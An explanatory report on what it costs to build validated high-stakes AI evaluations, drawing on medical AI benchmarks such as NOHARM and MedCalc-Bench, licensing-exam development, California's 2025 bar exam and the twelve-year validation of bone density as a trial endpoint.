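# The Cost and Funding of Validated High-Stakes AI Evaluations

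## What makes an AI evaluation validated and high-stakes

An AI evaluation gives tasks to an AI system and scores the results. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are usually tested with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or cases (items) that researchers can give to different models. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a model and quote them when they launch a product. A hospital or regulator may take the same score as a sign that the model is safe to rely on, but that conclusion requires much more evidence.

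Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what their makers claimed, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 32.4% gave a human baseline (people's scores for comparison), and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are rough because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

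Better evidence costs money, mainly because it takes time from doctors, lawyers or scientists. The number of hours needed depends on how someone wants to use the score.

### One medical item, from draft to score

NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, shows how building an evaluation takes physicians' time. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In each, a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient, and the specialist had answered from the patient's chart. Three physicians sampled these consultations and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. They then rewrote each case by hand, changing ages, lab values and medication lists to make the patient untraceable while keeping the clinical problem the same.

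Specialists then judged whether each case was representative and whether the recommended care was correct and complete, and every reviewer had to approve the case independently. In 61% of cases, the review led to minor changes in the recommendations or to extra case details. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. That works out to 67% of the candidate cases, though the quota of ten may have excluded some sound cases as well as weak ones.

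Building the rubric, the written list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer, required thousands of separate judgements. Eight language models generated good and bad actions for every case, and a physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. In the paper's simplified example of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while opioids and a trip to the emergency room are inappropriate. Three board-certified physicians, blind to one another's ratings, each scored every action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefit outweighed its harm. Each case averaged about 42 actions and 127 ratings.

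An AI system under test reads the case and writes a plan in its own words. The grader, also a language model, picks out the actions in the plan and matches them to the rubric, and another model checks the matches. Leaving out an action that the physicians rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and including one they rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. Errors count more the further the action's rating is from the midpoint. The final score combines the share of the system's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that it included.

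Wu and colleagues also had to show that the grader was reliable. On 1,410 test labels, its agreement with physicians had a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect. The team recruited 101 practising physicians to answer the same cases and kept part of the benchmark private.

### Validity and reliability

A selection manual from the California State Personnel Board defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the testing procedure. The two kappa figures are evidence about reliability, as is a further check in NOHARM, where specialists approved changes to each case that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions, so a score on one wording of a case does not reliably predict the score on another.

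Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score, not a property of the test itself. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of an eye-disease detector that performed very well against ophthalmologists' readings of stored photographs. Those results support using it to detect diabetic eye disease in such photographs, but showing that it works in a particular clinic requires separate evidence. Under the professional testing standards that the California manual reproduces, anyone who uses a test for an unvalidated purpose must justify that use.

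A test can be reliable and still invalid. An answer key with a mistake in it gives the same wrong mark every time.

### Three levels of evidence

Licensing and certification exams offer the most developed model of how to build this support. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in dividing it into four inferences. Scoring goes from a performance to a mark, and generalisation from the questions on the paper to all those it might have contained. Extrapolation goes from the test to real practice, and use from the score to a decision such as granting a licence. Exam bodies find scoring and generalisation much easier to support than extrapolation and use. AI evaluations fall into three levels, depending on how many of these inferences, taken in order, their evidence supports.

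At the expert-reviewed level, qualified people write the items and other qualified people check that each one is correct, clear and relevant. *ClinConsensus* (2026) presents a benchmark of this type, with 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with a reference answer and 30 scoring criteria. The paper describes it as a diagnostic benchmark "rather than a pass/fail certificate", which is a fair description of expert-reviewed benchmarks in general. A developer can use one to find a model's weak spots, but not to show that the model is good enough.

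An exam-grade test adds a content plan, a human baseline and a justified pass mark. For a professional exam, the content plan comes from a practice analysis, a study of what people in the job do. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating this study every seven to ten years. The pass mark needs an argument about error, since some candidates near it will wrongly pass or fail. NOHARM has a human baseline, and its specialties were chosen by how often doctors consult them, but it has no pass mark. The models tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the benchmark provides no basis for deciding whether 2.9% is low enough for a hospital.

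An outcome-validated test comes with evidence that its scores predict results in real use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as predictive validity. Medical certification has some evidence of this type. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, and another in which heart attack patients of certified doctors had 19% lower mortality. Certified doctors may differ from the rest in other ways, so neither result isolates what the exam measures. For a compulsory licence, researchers can't make even this comparison, because people who fail never practise. AI developers are better placed, since researchers can test a low-scoring model in a supervised trial.

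NOHARM is not outcome-validated, because its harm ratings are physicians' forecasts and nobody followed patients to see whether the harm occurred. Clinical trials have a similar difficulty with surrogate endpoints, which substitute a measure such as a blood test for the outcome patients care about.

### When the stakes are high

The American Educational Research Association's *Position Statement on High-Stakes Testing* applies the term "high stakes" to uses of test results that carry serious consequences for students or educators. The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* also ties the stakes to the decision that follows from the result. By extension, the use of an AI evaluation is high-stakes when a wrong decision based on the score would have serious consequences. Someone could approve a system that does harm or hold back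 one that would have helped. The second error is easy to overlook, but in NOHARM, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

A mathematics benchmark usually falls outside the definition. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Despite the expert review, 42% of the problems had errors, which Epoch AI addressed in a June 2026 update. The faulty scores may well have misled people about the pace of progress, but they did not decide anyone's treatment. If a government restricted models based on their FrontierMath scores, the same 338 problems would become a high-stakes test without any new evidence of their validity.

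A medical chatbot test is high-stakes once a hospital or health service acts on it, and who uses the chatbot matters as much as the model. In the randomised part of the NOHARM study, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those restricted to conventional resources. They still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good advice the model had given them. The model's score alone would therefore overstate what doctor and model achieve together. Patients need a separate study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) used the appropriate design, a preregistered randomised study.

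Biosecurity tests estimate whether a model would help an untrained person do dangerous biology. They are high-stakes because an error could mean releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or withholding one that is useful to medicine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. The benefit was much less clear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Model access cut the time and attempts that novices needed for cell culture, but people who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The paper warns that expert-written question sets may miss the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work demands. It also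 leaves open the possibility that the novices used the models badly. A study of novices attempting dangerous biology would settle the matter but would be unethical, so researchers have to use ordinary laboratory tasks instead.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench shows what can happen when even individual answers are not checked well enough. It tests a narrow clinical task, reading a patient's notes and calculating a medical score. One such score, LACE, estimates the risk that a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission soon after leaving hospital. A man who stayed four days gets 4 points, plus 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for his other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, so the correct answer is 11. For most numerical questions, the benchmark counts a model's answer as correct if it is within 5% of the stored answer, called the label.

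Software, not physicians, computed those labels. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note, and scripts for 55 calculators turned them into scores. The benchmark's makers then reviewed the test items by hand. Researchers adopted the benchmark widely, MedHELM (a suite of medical tests) includes it, and Anthropic reported results on it when launching Claude for Healthcare in January 2026.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the answers to the 1,047 test items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a code tool, calculated each answer five times without seeing the original label, and a new label was generally accepted if four of the five runs agreed. The runs agreed on 887 items. On 220 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than the tolerance, and on another 66 the runs indicated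 that the notes could not support the calculation. These 286 items, or 27.3% of the test, likely have wrong labels or cannot be computed.

The errors had several sources. In one item, GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin value for an albumin value. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Another item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

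Ye and colleagues regard 27.3% as a minimum because it counts all 160 unresolved items as sound. However, the figure relies on one model's judgement. Their earlier automated check flagged a similar 26.6%, but it used the same model, so both figures could reflect the same misreadings. They also cite a separate clinician review of the benchmark that recommended removing only 10.3% of the items.

As a firmer check, three physicians recomputed 50 items, with one physician per item. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, and the original labels matched 20% of the time. The 50 items came from those where the old and new labels disagreed most, so the 20% does not describe the whole benchmark. The comparison establishes that the new labels deserve more trust where the two sets disagree.

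The bad labels lowered the scores of good models. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models on the 887 items and got scores of 62.5% to 69.4% with the original labels. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected labels. Another language model produced most of the corrected labels, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that models were losing marks for correct answers. The bad labels also hurt training. The team trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the corrected ones. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% on the physician-checked items and the second averaged 51.9%.

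Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the benchmark's code and found more than 20 errors, including a misspelt variable name that removed the liver-disease points for every patient with liver disease. Even if every label had been correct, a hospital would have been wrong to read the score as a measure of clinical reasoning, because much of the difficulty was in remembering formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave a mid-range model the formula for each calculation, as a doctor with a calculator would have it, the model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%.

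### Building, running and replacing a test

Three costs are easy to confuse. Building covers everything up to the first usable score: writing and reviewing items, making the rubric, checking the grader, collecting a human baseline and, for an outcome-validated test, studying real use. Expert time is the bottleneck. Ye and colleagues write that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not," and estimate that getting physician answers for the rest of the MedCalc-Bench test would have taken at least ten times the clinician time they had.

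Running an evaluation means giving a system the test and grading its output, and this cost recurs with every new model. It can be large even when the test items cost little to write. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 existing open problems in mathematics and had a computer check the proofs, which removed the need for a rubric or a panel of graders. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem. One full run could therefore cost up to $20,400 (68 × $300), and runs of all five systems up to $102,000, in 2026 US dollars and excluding staff time.

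Replacement includes repairing items, adding new ones and eventually building a new test. Some items contain mistakes, as in FrontierMath, while others are sound at first but go out of date. The official US conversion factor for high doses of methadone was once 12 and is now 4.7, so a label based on the old factor is now wrong. Licensing exams have the same problem. When advice on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, related items on the US medical licensing exam had to be reviewed. AI tests are also prone to contamination, when items or close copies get into a model's training data, and to saturation, when leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A private set of items helps against contamination. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on NOHARM's public cases, it became nearly perfect on those but not on the hidden ones.

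The old version of a benchmark can stay in use after a corrected one is released. Revisions of MedCalc-Bench began to appear in November 2025, but when Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the results Anthropic published two months later, the figures fitted the original labels better than the corrected ones.

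## What it costs to develop a licensing exam

Licensing exams are the closest existing model for an exam-grade AI test, and some of their costs are public. In the 2000s, a multiple-choice question for a large US testing programme cost between several hundred dollars and about $2,500 to produce. Costs vary far more between whole programmes. California spent $2,000 a year on developing its exam for foresters, while moving the main business school admissions test to a new computer format cost $11.7 million.

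### From a study of the job to a scored item

Development starts with a practice analysis, which is a study of the job. LaDuca, Downing and Henzel (1995), in *Systematic Item Writing and Test Construction*, describe a method for medicine in which practising doctors keep diaries of their work. The diaries showed that most office visits involved patients who already had a diagnosis, so a committee of experts decided that most items should be about continuing care. The committee departed from the diaries in places, because an exam that matched them exactly would have consisted largely of check-ups and colds. It could also make room for rare conditions in which a mistake does great harm. These decisions produce the content plan, which sets how much of the exam each topic gets. The plan gives the exam body evidence that the exam tests the job rather than the item writers' interests.

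Experts then write the items. NBME, which develops exams for US doctors, draws on more than 400 medical school teachers, physicians and other health professionals. Its staff train them first, since medical experts don't necessarily know how to write fair items. Committees then review every item for relevance, clarity and fairness, sometimes over several rounds.

After expert review, exam bodies try the items on real candidates, a step that an expert-reviewed AI benchmark can skip. NBME places approved items in live exams without scoring them. Candidates try as hard on these items as on the others because they are taking a real exam. Birdsall (2011), in *Implementing Computer Adaptive Testing to Improve Achievement Opportunities*, a paper for England's exam regulator, notes that the US military's aptitude test carries one such item per exam. A shortage of candidates for these trials can limit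 a whole programme. NITE, which runs Israel's university admissions test, can try out and build at most 12 new versions a year because the country has too few candidates for more (NITE, 2018).

The trial gives two main statistics for each item. Difficulty is the share of candidates who get it wrong, and discrimination measures how closely success on the item correlates with success on the whole exam. An item that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones adds only noise to the score, and it may have a flaw such as a second defensible answer. Psychometricians are the specialists who do this analysis, and Birdsall puts the total pay and benefits of a psychometrician in the United States at $100,000 to $350,000 a year, in 2011 figures.

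Strict screening improves an exam but discards items that someone has already paid for. In *Determining Item Screening Criteria Using Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Bashkov and Clauser (2019) found that published minimums for discrimination ranged from 0 to 0.25 on a correlation scale, with no empirical evidence to support them. The two, who work at the American Board of Internal Medicine (which certifies specialists), propose choosing the minimum by simulation. They take the trial statistics of a large set of items, discard the items that fail a given rule, and build simulated exams from the rest, which simulated candidates of known ability then take. The benefit of the rule is the share of candidates who correctly pass or fail, and its cost is the share of items discarded.

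An exam body with few items to spare might refuse to discard more than 20% of its pool. One that licenses people for dangerous work might instead insist on classifying 95% of candidates correctly, and discard as many items as that takes. If each item costs $2,000, discarding 20% of a 500-item pool would mean writing off $200,000 (100 × $2,000).

Experts also set the pass mark. In the common Angoff method, each judge estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would get each item right. Averaging the estimates for each item and adding up the averages gives the score such a candidate should reach. Hess, Guille and colleagues (2008) describe the work as time-consuming and tiring, especially for long exams. Ten judges would have to make 2,000 estimates for a 200-item exam.

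The last step is equating, which puts scores from different versions of the exam on one scale. Without it, a candidate could fail just because they got a harder version. For as long as an item is in use, NBME's psychometricians watch for changes in how candidates answer it, and the organization's experts check that it still agrees with current guidelines.

### The price of one item

Luecht (2005), in *Some Useful Cost-Benefit Criteria for Evaluating Computer-based Test Delivery Models and Systems*, estimates that an item costs several hundred dollars to more than $1,500 on average. This covers writing, editing, testing the item on candidates, analysis and publication, but Luecht does not list studying the job or setting the pass mark. Some computer simulations cost thousands of dollars per item because they take more work to design and require more data from candidates to settle the scoring.

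A higher figure, $1,500 to $2,500 per item, is often cited as "Rudner (2010)". The source is a chapter by Rudner on the GMAT, the business school admissions test. The publisher dates the chapter to 2009, but Birdsall credits the same range to a 2007 paper by Rudner, so the prices probably date from 2007 or earlier. The estimate comes from inside the organisation that owns the GMAT, but Rudner mentions it only in passing, saying that costs are "often" in this range, and gives no breakdown or reference. Because it concerns an admissions test, it is not direct evidence about licensing exams.

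Later writers made the figure sound more precise. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, present it as the cost of one "operational" item, meaning one in use, that experts wrote individually. Rudner specifies neither condition. The difference affects budgets because if $2,000 is the cost of a draft and only 60% of drafts are kept, each retained item costs about $3,333 ($2,000 ÷ 0.6).

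Together, Luecht and Rudner support a range of several hundred dollars to $2,500 for a multiple-choice item, in prices of roughly 2005 to 2009. That range does not apply to a long clinical case with a rubric, which is closer to Luecht's simulations. Neither author says what the experts earned. If committee members work for free or for a small fee, an AI developer hiring the same people at market rates would pay more than the published costs.

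The number of items can matter more than the price of each. In Luecht's example, a programme that needs 200 new items a year at $500 each spends $100,000. Switching to an adaptive exam, in which a computer picks each item based on the candidate's earlier answers, would require four to ten times as many items and raise the annual cost to between $400,000 and $1 million. Gierl and Lai estimate that a bank of 2,000 items, the smallest workable size for an adaptive exam held twice a year, would cost $3 million to $5 million at Rudner's range of $1,500 to $2,500 per item.

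When the GMAT switched to an adaptive exam, the owner's contractor, Educational Testing Service, expected the change to cost $4 million to $7 million because it assumed the existing item bank was big enough. In mid-1996, after the owner had announced the change to its clients, the contractor realised that it had badly underestimated how many new items the exam would need. The final bill of nearly $11.7 million used up almost all of the owner's cash reserves. Some of the items an owner pays for may also never be used. In one later pool, the software never selected about 28% of the items.

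### Getting a computer to write the items

Test developers were generating items by computer long before chatbots. In the method Gierl and Lai describe, experts turn an existing item into a template by marking the parts that can change, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results in a surgical item about a hernia. The experts also specify which combinations make medical sense, and software fills in the template to produce hundreds of items. Some test developers call these items "clones" or "Franken-items" because they can look so alike.

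Building a template takes a lot of work, so the method saves money only when a programme needs many similar items. Kosh, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation*, estimated the cost of each step of template-based and manual writing for school mathematics. Templates became cheaper only when a programme needed at least 173 to 247 items in one narrow content area, such as working out the areas of shapes in grades four to seven. A test with ten such content areas would need 1,730 to 2,470 items for templates to be cheaper in all of them. The threshold in medicine could be lower, because doctors' time makes manual writing more expensive, or higher, because medical templates are harder to build. Either way, a benchmark with a few hundred varied cases would probably be too small for templates to save money.

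Reworking existing items is a simpler way to save money. Grosso, Dugosh and colleagues (2013), also at the American Board of Internal Medicine, changed the text of items so that a different answer became correct. The reworked items passed trials about as often as newly written ones.

Language models have removed much of the initial expense because they can draft an item from plain instructions, so the threshold Kosh and colleagues calculated is a poor guide to current drafting costs. The cost of the later steps is harder to reduce. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a critical review, considers saving money on trials by using fewer candidates per item and by losing fewer items to poor statistics. In a University of Alberta thesis, Gorgun found that language models showed promise as judges of generated items when given specific instructions about quality.

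Even so, someone has to find out how each new item performs. Gierl and Lai point out that the usual trial on candidates is often impractical for thousands of generated items, and predicting an item's difficulty statistically is only a partial substitute. Cheap drafting could even raise the total cost if it left experts with more weak drafts to review.

### California's attempt at a cheaper bar exam

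The State Bar of California tried to save money by replacing the multiple-choice part of its bar exam, which people must pass to practise law in the state. It had long used items from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not allow remote exams. ABA Journal's *Audit of California bar exam disaster blames poor planning, contract failures* reports that the State Bar, facing a $3.8 million deficit, decided to offer a remote option in February 2025, so it needed 200 items of its own. It hired the test preparation company Kaplan to write them. Daily Journal's *AI, technological cashouts and exam reform* puts the Kaplan contract at $8.25 million over five years, or $1.65 million a year. The contract also covered essays and practical tasks, so the total does not give a price per item.

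The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The State Bar signed the contract only six months before the exam, whereas NCBE may take up to three years to develop its items. The contract named the subjects but not the topics within them, and in October 2024 the State Bar discovered that several topics lacked items. Its psychometric contractor, ACS Ventures, drafted the missing items with AI. The State Bar tried only 49 items on people before the exam. By then it had missed the deadline for ordering NCBE's items as a fallback. Review panels and one subject expert checked all 200 items, while NCBE uses separate experts for each subject.

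After the exam, ACS Ventures identified performance problems in 40 of the 200 items, including some that failed to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. The State Bar removed 29 items from scoring, four more than planned, but still scored 19 of the 40 flagged items. Those 19 made up about 11% of the 171 scored items. The exam's items came from several sources, so the number flagged is not a measure of the quality of AI drafting alone. ACS Ventures had also written some of the items it was evaluating, and the auditor recommended that the State Bar keep such roles separate.

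The new exam cost the State Bar $5.1 million, excluding pending legal matters, so it saved no money compared with earlier exams. Those had cost an average of $7.7 million a year, or about $3.85 million for each of the two annual exams. The State Bar also lost at least $4 million in revenue through refunds and fee waivers.

Most of the public anger was about the exam software, which froze and crashed. The State Bar adjusted the scoring to compensate, which raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%. Meazure Learning, which administered the exam, had contracts worth $3.24 million, according to the California State Auditor. It later agreed to pay the State Bar $5.25 million and cancel a $1.36 million invoice, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar settles suit against Meazure Learning over exam snafu* (2026). The State Bar of California (2026) accepted the auditor's recommendations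 but disagreed with some of the findings. It has since proposed adopting NCBE's new exam from July 2028.

The shortage of time is relevant to the cost of good items, while the software failures mostly are not. The State Bar had a large contract and a willing supplier but still could not fit proper trials into six months. An AI developer that wants a validated test in time for its next launch would face the same problem.

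### Why many candidates make an exam affordable

Large exams can afford this process because candidates pay for it. Most development work costs the same whether 100 people or 100,000 sit the exam. Birdsall reports more than 200,000 GMAT candidates a year, so one year's candidates could have covered the whole $11.7 million conversion for less than $59 each. People who need a licence or a university place have little choice but to pay. Luecht describes fee increases of 200% to 500% as common when exams moved from paper to computer, and California's State Bar raised some of its fees to help cover its losses.

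California's exam for professional foresters has few candidates to share its cost. The California Board of Forestry's *Calculated Exam Costs and Estimated Staff Time for Application Review* lists between 45 and 82 candidates a year from 2020 to 2023. Development cost $2,000 a year, about the price of a single GMAT item, and grading cost $15,060 to $26,685 a year. Together they came to $350 to $387 per candidate, not counting staff time for reviewing applications.

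The foresters could not have paid for a GMAT-sized programme. If one year's candidates, about 61 on average, had to fund a question bank costing $3 million to $5 million, each would owe $49,000 to $82,000. Trying out questions on so few people would also give very rough statistics. The board's development budget is so small that it must either skip most of the steps NBME takes or rely on experts who work for little or nothing.

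AI tests also have few candidates, because a model counts as one candidate even if millions of patients use it. If 50 models a year took a test with the same $3 million to $5 million question bank, and fees had to recover that cost in a year, the fee for each model would be $60,000 to $100,000, excluding the cost of running the test. A developer can also decline to take part, unlike a would-be lawyer.

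But an AI test may not need such a large item bank. Exam bodies keep thousands of items largely because candidates remember them and share them with others. Evaluators who can keep a few hundred items private could use the same ones for every model.

### What carries over to AI tests

The early steps carry over to AI evaluations almost unchanged, except that the study of the job should cover the tasks people will give the system, which may differ from those in a doctor's normal working day. NOHARM did part of this study without diaries, by sampling real requests for specialist advice.

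Item statistics from human exams are much less useful for AI evaluations. Difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group answered an item, and Bashkov and Clauser stress that the right rule for screening items depends on that group. Every leading model may easily do a calculation that separates good doctors from weak ones, and some models may fail an item that nearly all doctors get right.

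Even changing a test's format can alter its statistics. Before the GMAT became adaptive, 2,545 people took both the paper and the computer versions in a 1996 study. Their scores needed adjustments of 20 to 40 points near the ends of the scale, and about 18% of candidates did not answer the last two quantitative items on the computer. If the same people score differently on paper and on screen, evaluators cannot safely assume that human statistics hold for a language model.

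Evaluators can collect new statistics from models cheaply, but there are too few models for the statistics to be reliable. Successive models from one developer share much of their design and training data, so twenty such models provide less information than twenty unrelated people. Saturation also makes the statistics outdated.

AI evaluators have a clear advantage in retesting, as long as the test items haven't leaked into the model's training data. People improve when they retake a test. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* cites average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on identical items and 0.22 to 0.23 on alternate versions. An unchanged model with no memory of earlier sessions doesn't improve this way, so evaluators can give it the same item a hundred times to see how consistent it is. They can also run one model on an old and a new version of a test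 to compare the versions. For a similar comparison, the GMAT's owner had to invite 10,196 people and offer them free exams to get 2,545 pairs of scores.

The pass mark is the hardest part of a licensing exam to adapt for AI. Margolis and colleagues note that professions usually require education and experience as well as an exam. Judges setting a pass mark for doctors imagine a barely competent doctor who has also finished medical school and treated patients under supervision. A model with the same score has done neither, so its score is weaker evidence that it is safe. Judges for an AI test would have to decide which errors a particular use can tolerate, and they would need the outcome data that NOHARM lacks to do so.

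## What it costs to validate a clinical trial endpoint

Judges could set a defensible pass mark for a medical AI system if they knew which scores go with safe care. Drug developers have a similar problem with endpoints, the outcomes that clinical trials measure to decide whether a treatment works. Many endpoints are surrogates, which stand in for the outcome patients care about, so someone has to show that they predict it well.

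Validating a measure means gathering evidence that it is a sound basis for judging treatments, and its cost is separate from that of running a trial that uses the measure to test one drug. For osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, researchers spent about $2 million over 12 years validating bone density as a substitute for fractures. A single trial that counts fractures often costs more than $500 million. The validation looks cheap by comparison mainly because drug companies had already paid for the trials that supplied the data.

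### Biomarkers, questionnaires and context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and reviews the measures that trials rely on. Its guidance *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2014), replaced in 2020, defines a biomarker as an objectively measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood pressure and bone density are biomarkers that can serve as surrogate endpoints.

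A patient-reported outcome comes from the patient, usually through a questionnaire, and no doctor edits or interprets the answers. It is one type of clinical outcome assessment. Others include clinicians' ratings and physical tests, such as measuring how far someone can walk in six minutes.

Validation applies to a stated context of use, which sets out what the measure is for, in which patients and under what conditions. When the FDA (2025) accepted bone density as a surrogate, it specified total hip density, measured by one type of X-ray scan, in trials of post-menopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture. A company testing a drug in men would have to justify the surrogate separately. The FDA's approach follows the general principle that a score is valid only for a particular use.

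Developing a patient-reported measure begins long before anyone writes a question. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, a presentation by three FDA officials (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026), describes the steps in order. Developers study the disease and then work out which benefits and risks matter to the people who have it. Someone with heart failure, for example, may care more about getting up the stairs than about a laboratory value. Developers interview a wide range of patients and avoid leading questions.

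The developers then draft questions and ask other patients to explain in their own words what each one means. A larger group fills in the draft. Scores should stay about the same a week or two later for patients whose condition has not changed, and improve for those who get better. The developers rewrite or remove questions that fail these checks. The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, a well-known result of this type of work, dates from 2000 and covers the symptoms of heart failure, the physical and social limits they impose, and quality of life.

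To turn a working questionnaire into an endpoint, the developers have to decide what the trial will compare, such as the average score after 12 weeks or the share of patients who improve by a set number of points. They also need evidence about how large a change patients notice, because a big trial can detect a difference in average scores that is too small to matter to any patient.

### What a trial costs to run

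Drug companies rarely publish what their trials cost. Some of the best estimates are for 138 pivotal trials, which supplied the main evidence for the FDA's approval of 59 new drugs in 2015 and 2016. The median estimated cost was $19.0 million per trial, and the middle half of the estimates fell between $12.2 million and $33.1 million.

These figures are estimates from a cost model. Researchers entered 49 characteristics of each trial, including the number of patients, visits and countries, into software that the industry uses to price contracts. The software is based on 2,000 winning contract proposals and cost data from about 200,000 trial sites. For each trial, the researchers averaged six estimates, three assuming efficient management and three assuming inefficient management. The results are in US dollars at roughly 2015 to 2017 prices. They approximate what a contractor would charge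 and exclude the drug company's own spending on trial design, contractor supervision and the drug itself.

Costs varied with the type of endpoint. A clinical scale rates symptoms or functioning, and a clinical outcome is an event such as a death or a hospital stay.

| Type of endpoint | Number of trials | Mean estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 73 | $24.0 million |
| Clinical scale | 38 | $20.5 million |
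| Clinical outcome | 27 | $64.7 million |

Trials that measured clinical outcomes cost $64.7 million on average, 2.7 times the $24.0 million average for surrogate trials. The endpoint does not account for the whole gap, since the trials also differed in disease, length and comparison treatment. One heart failure trial that tracked hospital admissions and cardiovascular deaths cost an estimated $346.8 million. The other 26 outcome trials averaged about $54 million.

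Outcome trials are expensive partly because the events they count are often rare. If a treatment reduces the risk of some harm from p₁ to p₂, a trial with two equal groups needs about 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a halving of risk from 20% to 10% takes about 200 patients per group, while detecting a halving from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. At the 138 trials' median cost of about $41,000 per patient, the smaller trial would cost about $16 million and the larger one about $190 million. A surrogate avoids much of this expense because every patient provides a reading.

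A follow-up study added the drugs approved in 2017, for a total of 101 drugs and 225 trials. The median cost was $48 million per approved drug, with the middle half between $20 million and $102 million. The median cost per trial was still $19 million, but more than half of the drugs had at least two trials. The number of patients explained over three times as much of the variation in cost as the number of clinic visits.

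None of this money is spent on validating endpoints. A company that runs a trial with an accepted surrogate tests whether its drug changes the surrogate and assumes that the change will benefit patients.

### Twelve years on bone density

The only detailed price for validating a measure comes from *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and run for three to five years or more. A trial that measured bone density instead might need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million.

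Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, but regulators had a good reason to distrust it as an endpoint. In an earlier trial, fluoride treatment made bones denser without reducing fractures. Later research found that fluoride changed the chemistry of the bone, which made it more brittle as well as denser. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to get osteoporosis drugs approved.

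In 2013, a group of academics started a project called SABRE to test bone density again. They collected patient records from past trials and compared each treatment's effect on density with its effect on fractures. They needed this comparison because people with denser bones could have fewer fractures even if raising density with a drug did nothing to prevent fractures. The final dataset covered 52 randomised trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

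The main statistic was R², here the share of the variation in fracture results between trials that changes in bone density explained. An R² of 1 would mean that density predicted the fracture results perfectly. For spine fractures, and for all other fractures taken together, at least one density measure had an R² above 0.65, a common threshold for a strong surrogate. Hip fractures were rarer and the estimates less certain. The team calculated that a treatment would have to raise total hip density by 3.18% to predict a significant reduction in hip fractures.

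Getting the data took longer than analysing it. The records belonged to many companies and research groups, and some had changed owners in mergers, so the team had to find out who owned them and negotiate their release. The analysis was ready by about 2018, when SABRE submitted its first letter to the FDA. The agency gave its approval in December 2025.

Most of the $2 million came from private sponsors, including Amgen, Eli Lilly, Merck, Roche Diagnostics, Daiichi Sankyo and AgNovos Healthcare. Government support was small, and the team at times relied on grants from bodies such as the National Dairy Council. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health coordinated the work through its Biomarkers Consortium, which brings companies and public bodies together.

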